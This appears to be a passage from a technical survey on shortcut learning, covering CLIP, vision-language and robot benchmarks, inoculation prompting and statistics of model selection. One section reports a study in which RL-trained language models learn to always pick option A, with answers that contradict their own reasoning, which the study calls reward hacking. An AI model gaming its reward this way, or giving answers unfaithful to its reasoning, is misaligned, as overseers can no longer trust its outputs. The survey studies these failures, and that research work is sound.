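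Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal, a test made from natural photographs. They collected 300 to 800 pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

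The table shows 6 of the 21 CLIP models tested, starting with the one used to select the photographs. The image encoders get larger from B to L to bigG. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
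| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more carefully filtered data, such as DataComp1B, make CLIP more robust, while adding more web data alone doesn't reliably help. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs shrinks, but so does the number of errors on easy ones. Across all 21 models, the error rate on hard photographs was 1.5 to 2.1 times the rate on easy ones, and the ratio was no lower for the large models. In use, a larger model would make fewer mistakes, but an unfamiliar background would still roughly double its error rate.

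Networks trained on ImageNet also had smaller drops than CLIP. However, one CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the hard groups, and other CLIP models with similar training data probably share many of those failures. Earlier tests, on which CLIP looked more robust, had been designed around the failures of ImageNet networks. Together, the results suggest that each kind of training data produces its own shortcuts.

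The backgrounds may not cause the whole drop, because the easy and hard photographs show different animals. A vulture in a tree usually has its wings folded, while one in the sky has them spread. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method for classifying an object separately from its background. For two of the larger CLIP models, the gap was about the same with or without the method, at around 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so reliance on the background can't fully explain the gap.

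Training on captions can also introduce problems that an ordinary image classifier doesn't have. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class had an ambiguous name, such as "crane", or when a picture contained written words.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many newer models take a picture and a question and write an answer. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in such models by examining their mistakes. GPT-4o had got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading feature could explain. People then checked its suggestions and kept 194. In one case, a person holding an umbrella could lead a model to answer that it was raining, although the sun was visible.

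For each question, they then used an image generator to make ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 patterns, which form the SpuriVerse benchmark. The table shows results for 5 of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
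|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the original pictures, which suggests that the misleading features lead different models to the same wrong answers. GPT-4o's score is a poor measure of how it compares with the others, because the researchers chose the questions from its errors.

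With ten pictures in each set, a model can also reach the 30-point threshold fairly easily by luck. A model that was right half the time on both sets would reach it in 13% of cases, and at least one of three such models would reach it in 35% of cases if their errors were independent. So some of the 124 patterns may not be real shortcuts.

A general warning in the prompt helped somewhat. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, had a larger effect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures from some of the patterns raised its accuracy on the remaining patterns from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the model's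 ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts. The model may also have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the most obvious answer, because that answer was usually wrong in the fine-tuning pictures.

### Answers without an image

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmark tests often include, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro described disease in most of the medical images it invented. The preprint had not yet gone through peer review when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

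GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, when six benchmarks were run without the pictures. This figure includes lucky guesses, which can add a lot to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The researchers also fine-tuned a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the large models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

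These results show that the wording of the questions often predicts the answer. In the survey's terms, this is a spurious correlation in the benchmark, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model relies on it when the picture is present. Removing the picture can't establish this because, as in the dispute over texture bias, it shows what a model can do without a cue but not which cue the model follows when two conflict. Some of the text is also legitimate evidence, since a doctor reading a scan would consider the patient's age and symptoms.

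Another part of the study is closer to a conflict test. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the picture. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the remaining questions, with the pictures restored.

| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
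| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
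| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, the models answered about 70% of the remaining questions correctly when given the pictures, so they must have used the pictures. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images, they did about as well as random guessing among five options. They may have followed the text despite the picture or been unable to interpret the picture. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore much stronger on some benchmarks than on others. Without pictures, Gemini 3 Pro also kept only about half of its accuracy on these three benchmarks, well below the overall average.

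The training data may explain why a model would ignore pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that if the text nearly always predicts the answer, a model that ignores the picture has almost the lowest possible training loss, and that more data of the same kind can't distinguish it from a model that uses the picture. The training data also never include a question whose picture is missing, so a model has no examples of how to respond to one. Answering as if a missing picture were there is therefore a separate fault from using a shortcut, since a model could properly use every picture it receives and still fail to detect that one is missing.

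SpuriVerse covers models up to o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the missing-image study covers models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. We found no comparable test that clearly includes the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for those models.

### Teaching a language model to choose option A

Later training can also add a shortcut that the pretrained model didn't have. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A in the biased version, but could be in any position in the unbiased one. Every label was correct in both versions, but the biased version is a case of incomplete supervision because always choosing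 A earns the same reward as solving the problem.

They trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The researchers rewarded correct options and the right format, but not the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

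After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, about what a model that always chose A would score. After unbiased training, it chose A 33% of the time and was right 67% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time with 31% accuracy after biased training, and 26% of the time with 82% accuracy after unbiased training.

The models may still have been able to solve the problems. In one example, the biased Qwen2.5-3B model correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but chose A. The table shows how often a model's reasoning contained the correct number but the model chose the wrong option. The last column shows the same rate after 200 further training steps on unbiased questions.

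| Model | Unbiased training | Biased training | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The rates depend on the counting method. When another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer, the rate for the biased Qwen2.5-3B was 65.9%. By either count, the model kept the core ability even though the shortcut decided its answer. Last-layer retraining showed much the same for bird recognition in image networks.

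The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut. One possible reason is how GRPO computes advantages. If all of a model's answers to a question are correct, they get the same reward and an advantage of zero, so training on that question doesn't make the model more likely to choose A. But Llama 3.1 8B learned the shortcut despite its size. The order of training may also have mattered. The models first had to answer with a single letter, then with a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage with reasoning before the letter. In the first two stages, they had to choose before they could work out the answer, which would make them more likely to use the shortcut.

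The bias toward answer A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and management, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. Two of the three versions still chose A about 84% of the time after the corrective training. Fifty questions is a small sample, but a developer who checked only mathematics could easily overestimate how well the correction had worked.

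### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built from a pretrained model that handles images and text. It learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It can ignore the instruction if the scene already reveals the task.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced this failure by fine-tuning a robot policy called π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they gave the robot the second task's instruction but filmed from the first task's angle, it performed the first task. The robot succeeded in only 20% of trials with mismatched instructions and camera angles, and they scored its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

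They trace the problem to how people assemble large robot datasets, by combining smaller ones from different laboratories. Suppose that a dataset has two equal parts with no tasks or camera angles in common, and that tasks and angles vary independently within each part. The normalised mutual information between task and angle is then

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the tasks and the angles within both parts. With one task and one angle in each part, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so the angle completely determines the task. With four equally common tasks and angles in each part, $C$ is 8 bits and $\bar I$ falls to 0.33. The angle still reveals which part a demonstration came from, but the policy now needs the instruction to choose between four tasks. Variety doesn't help if each new angle comes with its own task. In a simulation where Xing and colleagues increased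 the number of angles from 2 to 10 in this way, success in crossed trials fell to zero.

Adding overlap between the parts worked better. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, the policy stopped using the shortcut and its success rate in crossed trials rose to 75%, although it still had no demonstrations of either original task from the other angle. Generating artificial views of each task from the other angle raised the success rate to 55%.

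The choice of pretrained model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, then tested them with the angles swapped. They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing, which adds a classifier trained to identify the task from the visual features alone. Training also changes the visual features to make this harder, so the instruction becomes the more dependable source of information about the task. The table gives the results for swapped angles.

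| Policy | Success | Followed the angle | Success with scrubbing | Followed the angle with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |

Although SmolVLA is much smaller than π0, it never used the camera angle to choose its task. Without scrubbing, it still failed to perform the right task from an unfamiliar angle 90% of the time.

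On a real robot, the version with the older backbone followed the cup's colour in 17.5% of crossed trials when colour was the only cue. When a towel in the background also indicated the task, it followed the cues every time. Scrubbing then raised its success rate from 0% to 100%, but this result comes from one training run and 20 trials per arrangement.

Scrubbing requires task labels, and it failed in one of three runs with π0.5. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength partly by success in the crossed trials, just as others tuned methods on Colored MNIST's test environment. They acknowledge that there is still no reliable way to set the strength from ordinary training data.

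### Asking for the shortcut during training

Because a language model can follow instructions, a developer can also use them to supply the missing information. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. They want the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it in general.

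In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the shortcut easier to find. The researchers then tested the model on reviews where the link between ambiance and score was reversed.

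The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by training on the biased reviews. Even the worst of the six prompts clearly beat training normally and adding a corrective instruction only at test time. Stating the link as a fact, as in "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", worked better than ordering the model to score those reviews higher. Naming the category also worked better than referring vaguely to reviews "about ambiance".

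The prompt had to name the right shortcut. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt instead described reviews about food or shoe size as having higher sentiment. The method can't protect against a shortcut that nobody has noticed, and neither can marking a region or projecting out a concept in an image network.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why this works. Let $T^*$ be the level of the unwanted behaviour in the training data, and $T_s$ the level that the original model already shows when given the instruction. Training then changes the behaviour without the instruction by

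$$\Delta=k\,(T^*-T_s),$$

where $k$ measures how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. For example, suppose that $T^*$ is 90 and $k$ is 1. If the model shows the behaviour at a level of 10 under a normal prompt, ordinary training raises it by 80. If the instruction alone brings it to 85, training with the instruction adds only 5. This resembles gradient starvation, except that here the instruction takes away the training signal for the shortcut.

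The model also predicts that the best prompts are those that produce the most unwanted behaviour before training. In the review experiment, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour a prompt produced before training and how well the prompt worked was 0.90, so a developer can compare candidate prompts without training on each one. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings where it could be measured. Comparing prompts this way failed for the Qwen 2 base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not respond to the prompts.

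Inoculation can suppress a wanted behaviour that overlaps with the unwanted one. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for brevity during training kept the model from becoming brief while it still learned to be playful. Asking for playfulness kept it from becoming playful but also from becoming empathetic, presumably because playful answers are often also warm.

The inoculated model could also still use the shortcut, and it relied on ambiance more when the researchers put the ambiance instruction back at test time. Preliminary results from two other experiments suggested that longer training weakened the protection. The researchers tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would have stopped the models trained by reinforcement learning from choosing option A.

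## Choosing a model and deciding that it is fixed

A developer who tries several methods and settings must choose among many trained models. Most developers choose by accuracy on held-out data from the training source. But models that score equally well on that data can behave very differently on data from other sources, even when they were trained with the same code and data.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

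In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. They contrast this with cases like Colored MNIST, where the shortcut lowers the training loss, so every run should have the same defect. In an underspecified procedure, arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights, can determine how a model behaves when the data change.

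To test this, they trained the same model many times with different random seeds and compared the results on stress tests, which are data designed to check a particular property. One experiment used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Another used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. These copies differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

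| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With 50,000 test images, sampling error on the pixelated set is about 0.2 points, so it can't explain a spread of 2.4 points. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 ResNets would get about 25% of the pixelated images right and the worst about 14%. Ordinary accuracy didn't reliably predict which models would do better on the pixelated images.

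Pixelation isn't a shortcut, so this experiment doesn't show that the networks had learned different shortcuts. An experiment with language models comes closer to showing this. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone named by profession, and measured the correlation between each model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the wording of each sentence was enough to determine whom the pronoun referred to.

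D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks, differing only in the random seed for fine-tuning, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test photographs. Smaller test sets produce more variation, but that alone would be unlikely to explain a difference this large (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. A hospital that referred patients using a fixed probability threshold could therefore get different results from the two.

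They found weaker evidence in a similar test on skin conditions. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between networks than expected by chance (p = 0.03), but they had examined four types and describe the result as exploratory.

A developer who retrains an approved model with a new seed therefore has to test it again, even if nothing else has changed.

### The best of many models on a small group

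Stress tests can distinguish models that ordinary accuracy can't, but only if the tests contain enough images. If a model is 80% accurate on a minority group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 12.6 percentage points with 10 validation images from that group and 3.5 points with 133, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set.

When two models classify the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If these make up 20% of the 133 images, the standard error of the difference between the models is

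$$\sqrt{0.20/133}=3.9\ \text{points},$$

so a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one model is better.

Choosing the highest of many scores also introduces a bias, as Delzer and Bender found when tuning on very small groups. The highest score is usually due partly to luck, which won't recur on new images. The table assumes that a developer tries 50 settings and that the models' errors are independent.

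| | 10 images | 133 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at 80% accuracy | 12.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Typical best score if all 50 models are 80% accurate | 100% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing the best model if one is 90% accurate and 49 are 80% accurate | 6% | about 75% |

With 10 images, about five of the models with 80% accuracy would get every image right by luck, so even if the better model got a perfect score, it would usually tie with several others. Models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

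For a single model, measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward. If a model is 80% accurate on each of four groups and each group has 133 images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 76%. A developer can avoid the upward bias from choosing the best of many scores by selecting the model on one set of images and measuring its accuracy on another, which has to stay unused until the choice is final.

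### Which accuracy to select by

Average accuracy can be measured without group labels, but rare groups barely affect it. If a validation set has the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% raises the average by only 0.35 points. A half-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land would cancel that gain. This helps explain why worst-group accuracy fell when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned their models by average accuracy.

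Selecting by worst-group accuracy avoids this problem if each group has enough images, but it covers only the shortcuts that someone has labelled.

A developer can instead select the model by its accuracy on labelled data from the place of use, which doesn't require identifying the shortcut. With 400 such images, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 2 percentage points. The sample reflects how the shortcut relates to the label at that site, but a random sample will still include few rare cases, and another site may differ. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends testing each trained model on several domains. It also notes that, before DomainBed set out explicit selection rules, researchers may have used test data to help choose settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the improvements reported before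 DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation.

### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle appears on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. The table shows how two simple rules would perform.

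| Background | Object | Share of training images | Rule that uses only the background | Rule that uses only the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | Right | Right |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | Wrong | Right |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | Right | Wrong |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | Wrong | Wrong |

Both rules have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. If a correction moved a model from the background rule to the object rule, neither number would change, and a test that swapped only the background would make the correction look perfect. Li and colleagues therefore report how far accuracy falls when only the background, only the object, or both conflict with the label.

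They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none in the validation set do. For a test called ImageNet-W, they added a similar watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. CLIP models lost 3.6 to 4.9 points. Web images of the kind used to train CLIP also include watermarked cartons.

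The drop in overall accuracy probably exaggerates how much models use the watermark to recognise cartons. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of its 26.7-point drop may have come from the watermark covering or distorting the picture. More specific evidence is that the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on actual cartons by 40 points, although it contains no information about what is in the picture.

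Li and colleagues conclude that many methods reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another, but one of their comparisons is weak evidence of such a trade-off. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to make a network rely less on texture, raised the watermark's benefit for cartons from 40 points to 52. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 12-point difference is six photographs. The same training also reduced the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark, from 26.7 points to 17.3.

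*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) gives clearer evidence from language tasks in which the researchers controlled every cue. They trained BERT on pairs of sentences or number sequences and added two cues that were unrelated to the task but correlated with the label. They corrected for one cue and left the other in place to represent a shortcut that nobody had noticed. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym. The cue they corrected for was a particular verb, and the cue they left in place was whether the two sentences began with the same phrase.

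The table shows the effect of giving less weight to training examples that the known cue predicted well. The cue columns give the probability that the model's answer agreed with the cue, so 0.5 means the cue had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on examples without the cues.

| Task | Known cue, before and after | Hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy without cues, before and after |
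|---|---|---|---|
| Find the greater number | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare sums | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.904 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.979 → 0.501 | 0.687 → 0.995 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical statements | 0.847 → 0.492 | 0.637 → 0.904 | 100% → 99.7% |
| Common-sense pronouns | 0.924 → 0.474 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

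The correction removed the known cue's influence in every task, but the hidden cue's influence grew and the models did not get better at the tasks. On the logical statements, the corrected model was almost perfect when tested without any cues, yet it followed the hidden cue about 90% of the time when the cue was present. A test without cues therefore isn't enough to decide that a model is fixed.

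The change does not always happen. A gentler correction, which makes the model less confident on examples that the known cue predicts well, increased the hidden cue's influence in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. It also left more of the known cue's influence in place in most of the six tasks.

### Whether the benchmarks measure the right thing

A developer can't rely on published benchmarks to avoid much of this testing, because different benchmarks rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that in published results for 22 methods, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second-to-last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

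Small groups may explain part of the disagreement. Bell and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for NICO++ that include 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. The worst group might therefore contain only 45 images, or 15 images tested in three runs. With 45 images, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 7 points, larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation across the methods' published scores.

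Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. An ERM model should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. They measure similarity by how much the shortcut adds to the difficulty of the task:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group test labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group test labels}\mid\text{ERM model})}.$$

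A large $K$ means that giving the groups equal weight in training makes the model much better at predicting the worst group's labels. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the shortcut doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA did comparatively well on all three requirements, while ImageNetBG, a test with altered backgrounds, met none of them.

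They recommend that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This gave the highest accuracy on five of eight datasets, counting one tie. But its average accuracy over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always resampling to draw rare groups more often and 71.5% for always using group DRO. Simple resampling therefore seems a reasonable default, and the choice between these strategies matters less than testing the resulting model.

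Researchers also disagree about what to conclude from benchmarks that test models on data from new sources. On many of these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Many researchers have taken this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks don't include the kinds of shift that would make a shortcut harmful.

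The two-feature model behind Li's threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose that models follow the shortcut on a share $h$ of the examples where it disagrees with the core feature. Their accuracy is then

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2}+h\,\frac{\rho-\gamma}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are the core feature's and the shortcut's correlations with the label. If the models differ only in $h$, each point of ordinary accuracy gained by relying more on the shortcut changes shifted accuracy by

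$$\frac{\rho_{\text{test}}-\gamma}{\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma}\ \text{points}.$$

In Colored MNIST, this value is −6.5. If colour were still right on 80% of the test images, the value would be +0.5, and using the shortcut would raise a model's benchmark score. Real models also differ in general skill. Greater skill tends to raise both accuracies, which could hide the harm from a shortcut.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden harm by training hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searching the shifted test data for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They checked each selection with models they had not used in the search. For 1,800 chest X-ray models, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set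 but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that models that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

These subsets don't prove that a shortcut caused the failures, because the search selected images that showed this pattern. Wrong labels could also contribute, since in a two-class task a model will disagree with them more often as it improves. The researchers argue against this explanation because the pattern didn't appear in the images that models most often misclassified. Such subsets were much smaller in some datasets, such as PACS, where they made up 6% of the test images. The results still show that a high overall correlation can't rule out serious failures on part of the data.

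Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports the first team's advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages over several datasets. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that the web-scale data used to train large pretrained models may already cover the domains that a benchmark treats as new.

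### A procedure for accepting a model

The following steps address these failures. A developer should set the required accuracy before looking at any results.

1. Train the chosen method with several seeds and test each model separately. D'Amour and colleagues' networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy but differed on pixelated images and on a new camera. Approve one set of trained weights, and repeat the tests after any retraining.
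2. Count the images in the smallest group. To show with about 95% confidence that accuracy is above 80%, a model has to get about 86% of 133 images right. With 10 images, even a perfect score isn't enough, because an 80% model has an 11% chance of getting one.
3. Select the model on one set of images and measure its accuracy once on another, since the best of 50 equally good models can appear 8 points too accurate even with 133 images.
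4. Test every known shortcut separately and in combination, both before and after a correction. In UrbanCars, a model could switch from the background to the object without any change in its average or worst-group accuracy.
5. After each correction, search again for shortcuts that nobody has named, and test any that turn up with examples in which they point to the wrong label. Ravichander and colleagues' corrected models followed a hidden cue that a test without cues could not reveal.
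6. Test the final model on labelled data from each place of use and break the results down by type of case. The method's rank on a benchmark can't replace this test, because benchmarks disagree, and the chest X-ray results show how a good overall score can hide failures on particular patients.
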